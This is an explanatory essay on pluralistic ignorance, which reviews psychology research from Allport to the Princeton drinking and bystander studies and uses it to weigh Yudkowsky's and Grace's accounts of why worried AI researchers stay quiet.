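# Pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers: why people who fear serious AI risk keep working as usual

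## What pluralistic ignorance is and how to recognise it

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers tell pollsters there is a sizeable chance that the technology they are building will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most of them still train models, write papers and apply for jobs at the companies with the most capable systems. One proposed explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think most others do not, and act on that mistaken belief. On this account, worried researchers see their colleagues acting calm, conclude that those colleagues are not worried, and act calm too, which leads other worried researchers to the same conclusion.

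There are rival explanations. Social pressure may slow caution without blocking it, researchers may know the danger and stay for other reasons, or most of them may not be very worried. Each of these would produce much the same outward behaviour as pluralistic ignorance, so telling them apart requires a fairly exact idea of what the term means and what evidence would count against it.

### A century of the idea

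The American psychologist Floyd Allport described pluralistic ignorance in 1924, calling it the illusion of universality of opinions. He argued that social life depends on knowing what other people feel and do, which people have to infer from limited and sometimes misleading signs. The term "pluralistic ignorance" dates from a 1931 book he wrote with a student, Daniel Katz. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) recounts an early case from Katz's survey of college students. Most white fraternity members said in private that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed most other members did object, and most of them consistently voted to keep minorities out.

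In pluralistic ignorance, the members of a group are confident about what the group thinks, but they are wrong. They must share the mistake, so a single fraternity member who misjudges what his brothers think is not an example.

Another of Allport's students, Richard Schanck, found something similar in a small community he called Elm Hollow. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes the role of "Mrs. Salt", an outspoken and very conservative church leader there. Hardly anyone contradicted her in public, so church members assumed that the others agreed with her, but in interviews they turned out not to.

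Psychologists then mostly dropped the subject. Miller counts 13 entries for the term in the main psychology database over the five decades after it was coined. Interest returned with work on small groups. Bibb Latané and John Darley used the idea to explain why bystanders fail to help in emergencies, and Irving Janis saw it in committees whose members each took the others' silence for agreement. Miller and Cathy McFarland applied it to lectures where nobody asks a question and every confused student thinks the rest have understood. In one of their experiments, which Wardwell describes, participants sat alone with a nearly incomprehensible paper and could fetch the experimenter if they had serious trouble with it. None of them did, but they estimated that 37% of other participants would.

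Research has since picked up. Sargent and Newman (2021), in *Pluralistic Ignorance Research in Psychology*, found more than 60 empirical articles published since the field's previous review, over 20 years earlier. Miller thinks the term now covers two somewhat different things. In a large group, where nobody can observe everyone, people misjudge the others by generalising from the loudest members. A 1972 study at Vassar, then a very liberal college, found that students overestimated how liberal their peers were, which its author attributed to a vocal minority of the most liberal students and faculty. In a small group, people can observe everyone but still misjudge the others, because they all keep up a calm front and each takes the others' calm as real. Both can happen in AI research, where people know the worldwide field largely through a few prominent voices but also work in small teams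 whose members see one another up close.

### The Princeton drinking studies

The best-known modern demonstration comes from Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who in 1993 published four studies of drinking at Princeton University. Princeton was a good place to study this because drinking there was highly visible. Most older students belonged to eating clubs that served free alcohol three nights a week, but what students thought about the drinking while looking after a sick roommate the next morning mostly stayed private.

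In the first study, students rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits of Princeton students, and then how comfortable the average Princeton undergraduate felt. They rated their own comfort well below the average student's. If the sample was representative, the students as a group must have been wrong, because the average of their own ratings is the average student's comfort. They also underestimated how much other students' opinions varied.

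The gap in the first study could also have arisen because everyone answered about themselves first, or because "the average student" is vague. The second study therefore varied the order of the questions and added one about the student's friends, but the gap remained. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the experiments to test whether AI models can stand in for human participants, reports samples of 132 students in the first study and 242 in the second.

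An earlier survey shows how wide such a gap can be. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports on a survey by Perkins and Berkowitz (1986) that asked students to pick, from five statements about drinking, the one closest to their own attitude and the one closest to the general campus attitude. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but more than 60% chose one of those two for the campus.

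The other two Princeton studies looked at consequences. In one, Prentice and Miller questioned second-year students in September and again about eight weeks later. The men's private attitudes had shifted toward the position they wrongly attributed to the average student, but the women's had not. In the fourth study, 94 students answered questions about a new and unpopular ban on beer kegs. They thought the average student disliked the ban more than they did. Those who felt out of step in this way offered to collect fewer signatures against the ban and to spend fewer hours discussing how to protest. They also seemed more alienated from the university, judging by how many reunions they planned to attend and how likely they were to donate.

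This last result may have another explanation, because a student who minds a ban less than other people do has less reason to protest against it, whatever that student believes about the others. Prentice and Miller predicted that feeling deviant would hold students back regardless of their actual attitude, and Wardwell reports that the results matched this prediction. But the result is a correlation from one questionnaire on an issue that Wardwell calls relatively inconsequential.

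### A three-part test

The definition breaks into three claims, and a group has to meet all of them:

1. Many members privately hold the view.
2. They underestimate how many others hold it.
3. This error changes what they do.

Strictly, the definition requires a majority, since people are only wrong to think that most others disagree with them if most others in fact agree. The test is a little looser and does not require one. If 40% of a department is worried and everyone guesses 5%, the worried people have far more company than they think, and the error could still keep them quiet.

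Recognising pluralistic ignorance requires evidence of what people think in private, which public behaviour cannot supply. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* explains that pluralistic ignorance is hard to detect because people hesitate to give their real opinion when they expect others to judge them for it. That reluctance can carry over into interviews and surveys, so anonymous answers are better evidence than signed ones.

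The second part concerns second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what other people believe. As Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?* explains, researchers ask people for their own view and their estimate of the group's view, then compare the estimates with the average of the actual answers. Skipping that comparison is a common mistake. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes toward tattooed teachers, points out that the many studies showing people follow what they believe is the norm do not establish whether those beliefs are correct. It also predicts smaller errors among people who are directly exposed to their colleagues' attitudes, which would make pluralistic ignorance harder to sustain in a close-knit lab than across a whole field.

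The gap between someone's own view and their guess about others' views can mislead too. Miyajima and Yamaguchi (2017), in *I Want to but I Won't*, a study of why Japanese men do not take paternity leave, object to the usual practice of subtracting one from the other. On a six-point scale, a man who rates his own support for leave 6 and other men's 4 gets the same score as a man who rates his own 3 and other men's 1, though the first thinks other men support leave and the second thinks they oppose it.

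People also tend to underestimate large proportions and overestimate small ones, on almost any subject. They are therefore likely to underestimate how many people hold a majority view somewhat, even when they haven't misread anyone's reactions.

Miller points out that pluralistic ignorance can occur together with the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others are more like oneself than they are, though the two sound like opposites. Suppose half of a department is worried about AI, the worried half guesses that 30% are worried, and the calm half guesses 10%. Each half's guess is skewed toward its own view, which is false consensus, but both guesses are far too low. So if worried researchers give higher estimates of their colleagues' worry than calm researchers do, that is no evidence against pluralistic ignorance. The test is whether the estimates, taken together, miss the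 true figure.

Pluralistic ignorance about AI risk requires both that worry is common and that people underestimate how common it is. If half the staff at a lab are worried and say so at lunch, their colleagues know the worry is common, so something else must explain why work continues as usual. If 3% of a field are worried and everyone guesses 1%, people do underestimate the worry, but the field is calm because so few are worried.

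The third part is the hardest to show and the one that studies most often assume. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who held pro-climate views, by between 7.5 percentage points (Indonesia) and 20.8 (Brazil). Showing some participants the real polling figures for their own country did very little to change their support for government action or their willingness to change how they lived. Their willingness to voice a pro-climate opinion rose slightly, by 0.05 on a standardised scale, but the 90% interval (−0.02 to 0.11) includes no effect. These results support the first two parts of the definition and put the third in serious doubt.

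Schroeder and Prentice ran an experiment on drinking. They randomly assigned first-year Princeton students to one of two kinds of discussion in their first weeks on campus, and 452 students attended. In one kind, students saw and discussed evidence that they misjudge each other's comfort with drinking. The other kind was about making responsible personal decisions. In a follow-up with some of the participants four to six months later, students who had discussed the misjudgment reported drinking significantly less than the others. These are self-reports, but random assignment makes this much stronger evidence for the third part than the keg-ban correlation. The discussions of misjudgment seem to have worked by weakening the norm's influence on students. Miller notes that the effect was largest among students most open to social influence, as one would expect if social pressure had been causing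 them to drink more.

Correcting a misperception may change some behaviours but not others. Miller describes a 2005 experiment that corrected students' beliefs about how much sexual risk their peers took. Afterwards, women reported fewer partners and men reported more condom use. Neither group reported talking more with partners about safe sex, although participants had also set themselves that goal. Awkward conversations remain awkward after the misperception is corrected, and a worried AI researcher's first step is often to have one.

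### What it is not

Several things besides pluralistic ignorance also keep people quiet when they might have acted. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what would happen if everyone learned what the others really thought.

Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less obliged to act because others could act instead. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* explains that it sets in after people have recognised an emergency, whereas pluralistic ignorance makes them doubt that there is one. Suppose ten neighbours watching a house all know that it is on fire, but each assumes that someone else has called the fire brigade. Learning that the other nine are also alarmed would not help, and might make each of them more certain that someone had called.

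Preference falsification means misstating one's private views in public because of social pressure. It differs from pluralistic ignorance, which is a mistaken belief about what other people think. Preference falsification often causes pluralistic ignorance, because people take each other's insincere statements as evidence of what they believe. But it can also happen when nobody is mistaken about what others think. Villagers who know that their neighbours loathe the governor may still cheer when the police are watching, and they would learn nothing new from a poll.

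In an information cascade people choose one after another, and each sets aside private evidence because the earlier choices seem to outweigh it. A tourist who has heard good things about one restaurant finds it empty, goes into the full one next door, and honestly concludes that the full one is better. The tourist's own opinion has changed. The student in the silent lecture hall is as confused as before. (The line can blur with time, as the Princeton men's drift toward an imaginary norm suggests.)

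Plain disagreement is also different from pluralistic ignorance. If a researcher expects catastrophe and nobody else in the lab does, the researcher is right to think their colleagues are calm, and a poll would confirm it.

### Common knowledge

Correcting second-order beliefs one person at a time may not be enough. Suppose every member of a department opens a sealed envelope and reads that 60% of the department is worried. Each now has the right second-order belief but doesn't know that the others got an envelope. Someone thinking of speaking up at the next meeting might still expect blank looks because, as far as they can tell, everyone else still believes worry is rare.

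The department lacks common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everyone in the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked. The child's shout makes this common knowledge because they all hear it and see the others hear it, and then it is safe to laugh.

Published polls can help expose pluralistic ignorance. In 1938, Katz and Schanck described how supporters of the American ban on alcohol had tried to suppress straw polls, and claimed that Prohibition "collapsed like a punctured balloon" once somebody made an objective count. The Depression and the lure of alcohol taxes surely also helped end it.

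The difference may also help explain why the Princeton discussions worked when the climate figures mostly did not. The Princeton students heard the evidence together with the people they were about to live among, while Geiger and colleagues' participants read alone, in an online survey, about strangers across the country. But the two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question. Drinking less at a party is a smaller thing to ask than changing how one lives, and the students had only just arrived and had few habits to break.

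## The view that researchers misread one another's calm

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that pluralistic ignorance holds AI researchers back. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. In a 2017 essay, he argued that a fire alarm, like the child's shout about the emperor, creates common knowledge, so nobody will look foolish for walking out. Alarms often ring when there is no fire, and Yudkowsky could not recall ever leaving a building that was really on fire. An alarm is therefore weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet people who would sit and watch the smoke will get up and leave when the alarm rings.

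Yudkowsky argues that there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. There will be smoke, but it "is always going to be arguable", so a researcher who waits for a sign everybody accepts will still be waiting when the first AGI arrives.

Much of the essay explains why the signs remain open to dispute. When a computer does something impressive, people learn partly that computers have improved and partly that the task was easier than it looked. Some had expected that a computer would need progress toward general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997, people mainly learned that chess didn't require such progress. Yudkowsky thought the 2016 victories of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, showed more than that, but he conceded that anyone could publicly argue that Go had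 turned out to be easy too.

He also thinks that experts judge how far off a technology is by whether they can see how to build it, and that not knowing how feels much the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

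Yudkowsky describes a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. From the audience, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two panellists tentatively answered, one with a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. He concluded that the researchers had expressed confidence about AGI to sound respectable, without having made a forecast. This is his own account of a single event, and people may hesitate over a hard question for other reasons.

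Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the institute, took up the argument in 2023. He started from a survey in which about half of the machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. He thought the field's public talk was "wildly out of step" with that. He wrote that people don't want to be the first in a given setting to express alarm, so they "default to looking vaguely calm" while they wait for someone else to do it.

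Bensinger listed this as one of four causes, which he offered together as only a partial explanation. The other three are that researchers think it cautious to predict modest effects, when a cautious engineer would prepare for large ones; that they expect AGI to resemble the systems they already know; and that they think of extinction abstractly, more like a story than a death in the family. None of these three requires anyone to misjudge a colleague.

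One reader replied that many researchers will give a probability in a survey even if they have no stable belief about the risk. If that is right, there may be little private worry behind their calm.

### The smoke-filled room

Both essays appeal to the bystander effect. Yudkowsky describes an experiment from Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the room. Among students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who had been told to ignore it. The experimenters also ran eight groups of three real participants, and someone reported the smoke in only three of them (38%). In the other five, nobody reported it even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

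The 38% reporting rate for groups is worse than it looks, because any of the three members could have reported the smoke. People who were alone stayed put 25% of the time. If group members had independently done the same, all three would have stayed put in about 1.6% of groups (0.25³), and someone would have reported the smoke in over 98%. Eight groups is a small sample, but at that rate the odds against five silent ones are about 20 million to one. Three independent people would produce a group rate of 38% if each had about a 15% chance of reporting. Company therefore seems to have cut each person's chance of reporting from 75% to about 15%, which is close to the rate for people sitting with actors.

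Diffusion of responsibility might explain some of this, since each member of a real group could have hoped that another would report the smoke. *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, names it as one of the two main causes of inaction in groups. This explanation fits the condition with the actors less well, because a participant who sees both companions ignore the smoke has little reason to expect either to report it.

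Later studies mostly confirm that people are less likely to act when others are present. *Bystander Effect*, a textbook chapter by Barleben and O’Mahony, describes a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, and under 53% did in groups. *The Bystander-Effect*, by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. The effect is real but much smaller than the smoke experiment alone would suggest.

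These pooled figures are weaker support for Yudkowsky than they seem, because they cover every way other people can inhibit someone from acting. In Latané and Darley's other famous experiment, which Barleben and O'Mahony also describe, participants sat in separate rooms and heard someone on an intercom apparently having a seizure. They were slower to get help when they believed more people were listening. But they couldn't see or hear how the others were reacting, so they couldn't have been misreading anyone's calm.

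Kinateder and Warren (2016) ran a better test in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*. They gave 150 people a dull image-matching task, half in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it, and set off a fire alarm ten minutes in. Across both settings, 26 of the 50 participants who were alone left. Another 50 stood beside a confederate of the experimenters, who glanced at the alarm and carried on working, and 9 of them left. When the confederate walked out instead, 38 of 50 left.

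The virtual setting weakened the passive confederate's effect. The published odds ratios imply that in the real room 17 of 25 people left when alone, 3 of 25 beside the passive confederate and 23 of 25 beside the active one. Diffusion of responsibility can hardly explain why so few left beside the passive confederate, because each person has to leave the building to escape a fire.

The same numbers are a problem for the fire-alarm metaphor. The alarm in the laboratory had a siren and flashing lights, and only 20% of the participants there thought it was part of the experiment. Everyone could hear it and knew that the person next to them could too. On Yudkowsky's account, this should have made it socially safe to leave, but 22 of the 25 people beside a passive neighbour stayed. The neighbour's behaviour seems to have mattered more than the alarm. This supports his broader idea that people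 take their cue from one another. But it also suggests that even an undeniable sign of AGI might not get researchers to act if their colleagues went on working, and that one colleague who visibly acts could get others to act without any such sign.

The presence of other people also discourages helping much more in some situations than in others. Fischer and colleagues found that the effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when the other bystanders were real participants instead of passive actors, and when they were not strangers. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported an experiment in which participants saw a man turn violent toward a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had someone with them. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

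It is not obvious which of these cases AI resembles. Fischer and colleagues think danger weakens the effect because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly. An AI catastrophe would be extremely dangerous, but the signs of danger are unclear, so the effect might not be weak. On the other hand, AI researchers work among colleagues they often know well, so the 10% figure from the condition with actors is probably a poor guide to how they behave.

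Some psychologists doubt that misread calm is the main cause of inaction even in the laboratory. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) argue that other bystanders increase a person's distress, which triggers a reflex to freeze or avoid the situation. Such a reflex might explain a few minutes of inaction in a smoky room, but not years of working as usual. The difference in timescale is also a problem for Yudkowsky and Bensinger, because a student in the smoky room has only minutes to work out what two strangers are thinking, while a researcher has years and can ask colleagues. Katja Grace, an AI forecaster who published a reply to Yudkowsky, accepts that the social pressure exists but thinks groups often overcome it without an alarm.

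### From a calm face to a wrong belief

Misread calm can keep a field quiet only if the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a lab's new model solves a problem years earlier than anyone expected. That might be a step toward something dangerous, or the problem might have been easier than people thought. A researcher who cannot tell which will sensibly want to know what colleagues think, because their reactions are evidence too.

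While looking for those reactions, the researcher does not want to seem panicky, so they mention the result in the tone they would use for any other. This takes no lying and little effort. Everyone else at the table is doing the same, so each person sees a group of well-informed people who seem interested in the result but not alarmed by it.

It would do no harm if they allowed for the performance. Suppose half of a researcher's colleagues are worried, 95% of the worried stay silent, and everyone who is not worried is silent too. The chance that a given silent colleague is worried is then

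(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) = 0.475 ÷ 0.975 ≈ 0.487.

Before noticing the silence, the researcher should have put the chance at 0.5, so the silence is almost worthless as evidence. Now suppose the researcher wrongly assumes that only half of worried people stay silent. The sum becomes

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.333.

The researcher now thinks that a silent colleague is probably not worried, with odds of two to one.

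This understates how wrong someone could be, because it assumes the researcher already knows that half of their colleagues are worried. Someone who doesn't know that might estimate the share from how many people speak up. Suppose 100 people in a department of 200 are worried and 5 of them say so. An observer who thinks that half of all worried people speak up will conclude that only 10 people, or 5% of the department, are worried. That estimate is too low by a factor of ten, and the observer's only mistake is the assumption about how many worried people speak up.

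The assumption is odd, since a worried researcher who keeps quiet knows firsthand that worried people keep quiet, but people do make this kind of mistake. In Miller and McFarland's experiment with the nearly incomprehensible paper, each participant knew that embarrassment kept them in their seat and apparently thought it affected everyone else less.

Yudkowsky adds that people misread themselves. Someone watching smoke come under a door feels uneasy and hesitant, and takes this for doubt about whether there is a fire. He argues that if it were doubt, they should feel it more strongly when a fire alarm rings, because an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. They don't, so he thinks the unease is about being seen to overreact.

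He suggests a way for researchers to check this in their own case. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, but feels too unsure to act on it, should imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do at those odds. If acting then feels much easier, uncertainty about the date did not cause the hesitation, because the evidence is the same in the imagined world. But agreement from everyone else would normally be a good reason for more confidence, so the exercise cannot fully separate embarrassment from reasonable deference.

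Other people's calm could therefore persuade a researcher that the danger is small, or it could leave the researcher's estimate unchanged and only make acting on it embarrassing. Yudkowsky's account mostly describes the second effect, and Kinateder and Warren's results slightly support him. After the alarm, their participants rated how much risk they had felt. The ratings did not differ significantly between those who had been alone and those who had been with a passive or an active bystander, and they did not help to predict who left. This support is weak because the difference between the groups came close to significance and half of the participants experienced the alarm in virtual reality.

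Colleagues' calm could affect surveys of AI researchers in two ways. If it only makes researchers embarrassed to admit they are worried, an anonymous survey should reveal the worry. But if seeing calm colleagues has persuaded researchers not to worry, they will honestly report low odds of catastrophe, and a survey will show little of what they might have thought on their own.

### How one missing speaker can keep a hundred quiet

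A mistaken belief about colleagues can keep one person quiet, but whether a whole field stays quiet may also depend on how people's decisions to speak affect one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. The threshold is the point where the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks, and it differs from person to person. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, votes and walking out of boring lectures, and he suggested that bystanders have "helping thresholds" too.

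Suppose 100 researchers will each speak up about AI risk once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first. The one with threshold 1 then speaks, followed by the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the first person speaks but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but it cuts the number of speakers from 100 to 1.

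Granovetter wrote the general rule as r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is at or below x. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already acted. In the original group of researchers, this happens at 100%, and in the altered group at 1%.

He imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens looking on while one troublemaker broke a window. The two crowds are almost identical, so he warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. The warning also applies to a calm research field, which might contain very few worried people or a great many who would each act if slightly more of their colleagues did.

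Nobody in Granovetter's crowd has to be wrong, though. All 100 people could know exactly how the others feel and still wait for someone else to move, because each is counting how many others have acted. A field's silence can therefore fit his model without being a case of pluralistic ignorance. The model describes pluralistic ignorance only if thresholds depend on what people believe about their colleagues. Suppose a researcher will raise the subject at a meeting if at least 20 of the 100 people there seem likely to be sympathetic. In fact 50 are, but the researcher guesses 5 and says nothing. Publishing the true figure would persuade this researcher to speak without anyone else going first, but it wouldn't persuade a colleague who is waiting until 20 people have spoken.

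The economist Timur Kuran explained revolutions by combining misjudged opinion with thresholds. In his account, people under a repressive government hide their opposition (preference falsification), so each underestimates how much there is. They also differ in how much visible opposition they need before they will show their own. A small event brings a few people into the open, which makes it safer for others, and a government that looked secure can fall within weeks. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, mention his work among the explanations of why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse surprised people. If AI research were like this, its present calm would be weak evidence of how long it will stay calm. But the account is hard to test in advance, because the same private opinions are compatible with both silence and sudden upheaval.

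Macy and Evtushenko also found that one missing person can decide the outcome in Granovetter's example only because everyone follows their threshold exactly. They instead gave each person a probability of acting that rises smoothly as the number already acting nears and passes their threshold. In the less noisy of their two main versions, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one person acting in a group of 100 has about a 45% chance of joining in anyway, while someone with a threshold of 30 has about a 0.3% chance. A single missing person therefore rarely stops a cascade for long, and much of the unpredictability Granovetter described disappears. A little randomness can even start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first.

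There have always been people willing to speak first about AI risk. By 2017 Yudkowsky could already point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, Elon Musk's tweets about it and the open concern of Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. On the threshold model, if a field stays quiet after all that, one more speaker probably won't change it. For the silence to last, there would have to be a wide gap in people's thresholds, with few willing to speak until many others have.

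### Two predictions

If researchers misread one another's calm, they should underestimate the share of their colleagues who are worried when asked to guess it. The error could be large. In the worked example, half of a department is worried, but an observer who judges by who speaks up might estimate 5%. If researchers' guesses turned out to be accurate, this explanation would be wrong, even if few of them voiced concern.

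The view also predicts that researchers who learn how worried their colleagues are will become more willing to raise the subject, move into safety work or turn down a project. The change should be largest among those who were already worried, and larger when researchers learn it together than when each reads it alone. One colleague who acts openly should also visibly affect the people nearby, as the confederate who walked out of the laboratory did. If researchers learn the true figures and carry on as before, then misreading their colleagues was not what kept them at work, though they may still have misread them.

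## The view that social pressure slows caution but does not block it

In "Beyond fire alarms", Grace (2021) argues that people in groups facing danger usually notice evidence bit by bit, mention it cautiously and grow bolder as others respond, until the group acts or drops the matter. On Yudkowsky's account, by contrast, worried researchers can either act before their colleagues do or wait for an alarm that will never ring. Grace doubts that anyone is waiting for an alarm or needs one.

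She tentatively accepts much of the psychology behind his argument. She uses the term "fear shame" for the expectation of being judged for looking afraid, which suppresses caution in public. But she thinks it slows the spread of concern without stopping it. If she is right, researchers may underestimate one another's worry for a while, but the error should shrink as they talk.

### What gets people out of a building

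Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge that it is acceptable to leave. Grace replies that people often don't leave when an alarm sounds. She describes a filmed rerun of the 1968 smoke experiment that added an alarm. The person who was alone got up to investigate, but people sitting with actors stayed put. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and quite a few assumed somebody would come and lead them out if it mattered. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. An evacuation expert said diners who could see the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish their meals.

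This evidence is fairly thin. The researchers never wrote up the rerun, Grace is unsure why the diners stayed, and many of her other examples are tweets about ignored alarms, some of which may have been drills. But Kinateder and Warren's experiment with a real alarm supports her view.

She also argues that when an alarm does empty a building, common knowledge is probably not the main reason. An alarm creates common knowledge only if everyone who hears it is sure that everyone else considers it normal to leave, and people who have seen others ignore alarms cannot be sure of that.

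She guesses that alarms mostly help by alerting people who have not noticed the fire, for instance because they are asleep. She found plenty of stories like that online, but she also recalls data showing that most people who die in fires are awake, and she says the evidence confuses her.

For people who already suspect a fire, an alarm provides evidence that does not depend on their own judgment. Friends can doubt someone's sense of smell, but they can all hear the alarm. It also gives people an excuse to leave, because the noise is so unpleasant that even someone who isn't afraid would rather be outside. Grace thinks free beer in the car park would also give them an excuse. A person can also say in advance that the smoke doesn't worry them but they will go if the alarm rings, so that leaving looks like keeping their word.

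In schools and dormitories, she thinks, people leave in large part because an authority tells them to. A student who stays inside risks a confrontation with the university police or the fire brigade. Whoever wrote the rule did so long before any fire and far from it, so they did not look frightened. A rule also settles how much caution to take. Without one, people who agree that something is wrong can still disagree about whether to look around or jump out of the window.

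Most of these mechanisms can work partially, and for one person at a time. Grace thinks people can already point to plenty of evidence about AI. It is easier to ask a colleague whether they have seen what the latest model can do than to say that AI seems scary. A researcher can also cite a survey Grace helped run, in which the median machine-learning expert put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%. AI has no equivalent of the dormitory rule, but Grace points out that people build fire alarms, and a university or a company could build one for AI, though its warnings would be no more reliable than its designers' judgment of the danger.

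### How concern escalates

Grace describes what she thinks normally happens when a room starts to smell of smoke. One person asks, curiously, whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and agrees that it might be smoke. A third frowns and gets up to look, and someone mentions that there is a lot of dry grass in the next room. Each remark is only slightly more worried than the last, so nobody risks much embarrassment, and the group ends up either concerned or reassured.

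A researcher might first remark that someone could misuse a new image-recognition system. If colleagues take that well, the researcher can express a little more alarm next time. Once a few people have risked their reputations by warning of a danger, others can join them without standing alone. Grace thinks the worried group may eventually give its members enough approval that they stop minding what outsiders think, at which point voicing fear mostly shows which group a researcher belongs to.

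A group's concern can also de-escalate. Grace was once standing in a city square with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. They remarked on it, joked about bombs and changed the subject. She believes they joked to test the mood, and that the more worried people relaxed when others only joked back. But she stayed worried and secretly looked for news on her phone. If some of the others were doing the same, this was a small case of pluralistic ignorance, and the conversation made it worse instead of correcting it.

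She has doubts about fear shame too. She finds many actions unrelated to fear just as hard in company, such as wearing a cape, correcting a professor's equation or getting up because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling outside the window. She calls people "groupstruck" when being observed hampers them in any way. She suggests, among other explanations, that walking out looks like a bid to lead the group, which is humiliating if nobody follows. If so, saying "I'm just unreasonably cautious" on the way out should make leaving easier, because it tells the others they needn't follow. If the problem is fear shame, saying it should make leaving harder. She suspects it would make leaving easier, but she cites no experiment.

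A general dislike of standing out can lead AI researchers to hide doubts about the danger as well as fears of it. In a lab where everyone talks about catastrophe, it would silence the person who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

### Caution without an alarm

Grace lists several dangers that people took seriously without, as far as she knows, any single event that made fear acceptable. One is ozone depletion. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong scientific support for the view that industrial chemicals called CFCs were depleting the ozone layer, and several countries then banned some uses of them. Grace, who had looked into the case only briefly, compares this to one person smelling smoke, finding a fire and coming back to tell friends. But an official report that everyone can cite is quite close to an alarm, so the case shows that worried people can create an alarm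 but does not show that they can do without one.

Grace says she doesn't know enough about nuclear weapons to judge that case. *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), from AI Impacts, the research group she co-founded, describes some of its early history. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, saw that it could be used in explosives, and by 1936 had persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. Other scientists mostly took no interest for at least five years. After fission was discovered in late 1938, Szilard and a few allies convinced many leading physicists and journal editors to withhold results that might help Germany. Szilard acted early, as Grace would expect, but his concern spread only after the startling discovery of fission and with a war beginning. It also didn't lead to restraint overall, since Szilard and Albert Einstein urged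 President Roosevelt to pursue the bomb.

Her list also has a selection problem. She listed dangers that she recalled had led people to be cautious. Dangers that a group noticed and then dismissed with jokes would be much harder to remember.

### The pause on recombinant DNA research

Her most useful case for AI is the one in which the researchers themselves were worried. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, phoned Berg to object.

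*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), an earlier study of the episode, reports that the call annoyed Berg and that he argued back. He then asked other colleagues, and most of them also opposed the experiment. One of them, David Baltimore, talked it over with him for a night and concluded that the danger was probably small but that nobody could call it zero. Berg postponed the experiment that autumn. He had asked his colleagues what they thought because Pollack had been willing to irritate him. Pollack later said that he was free to worry because his own research did not depend on the technique.

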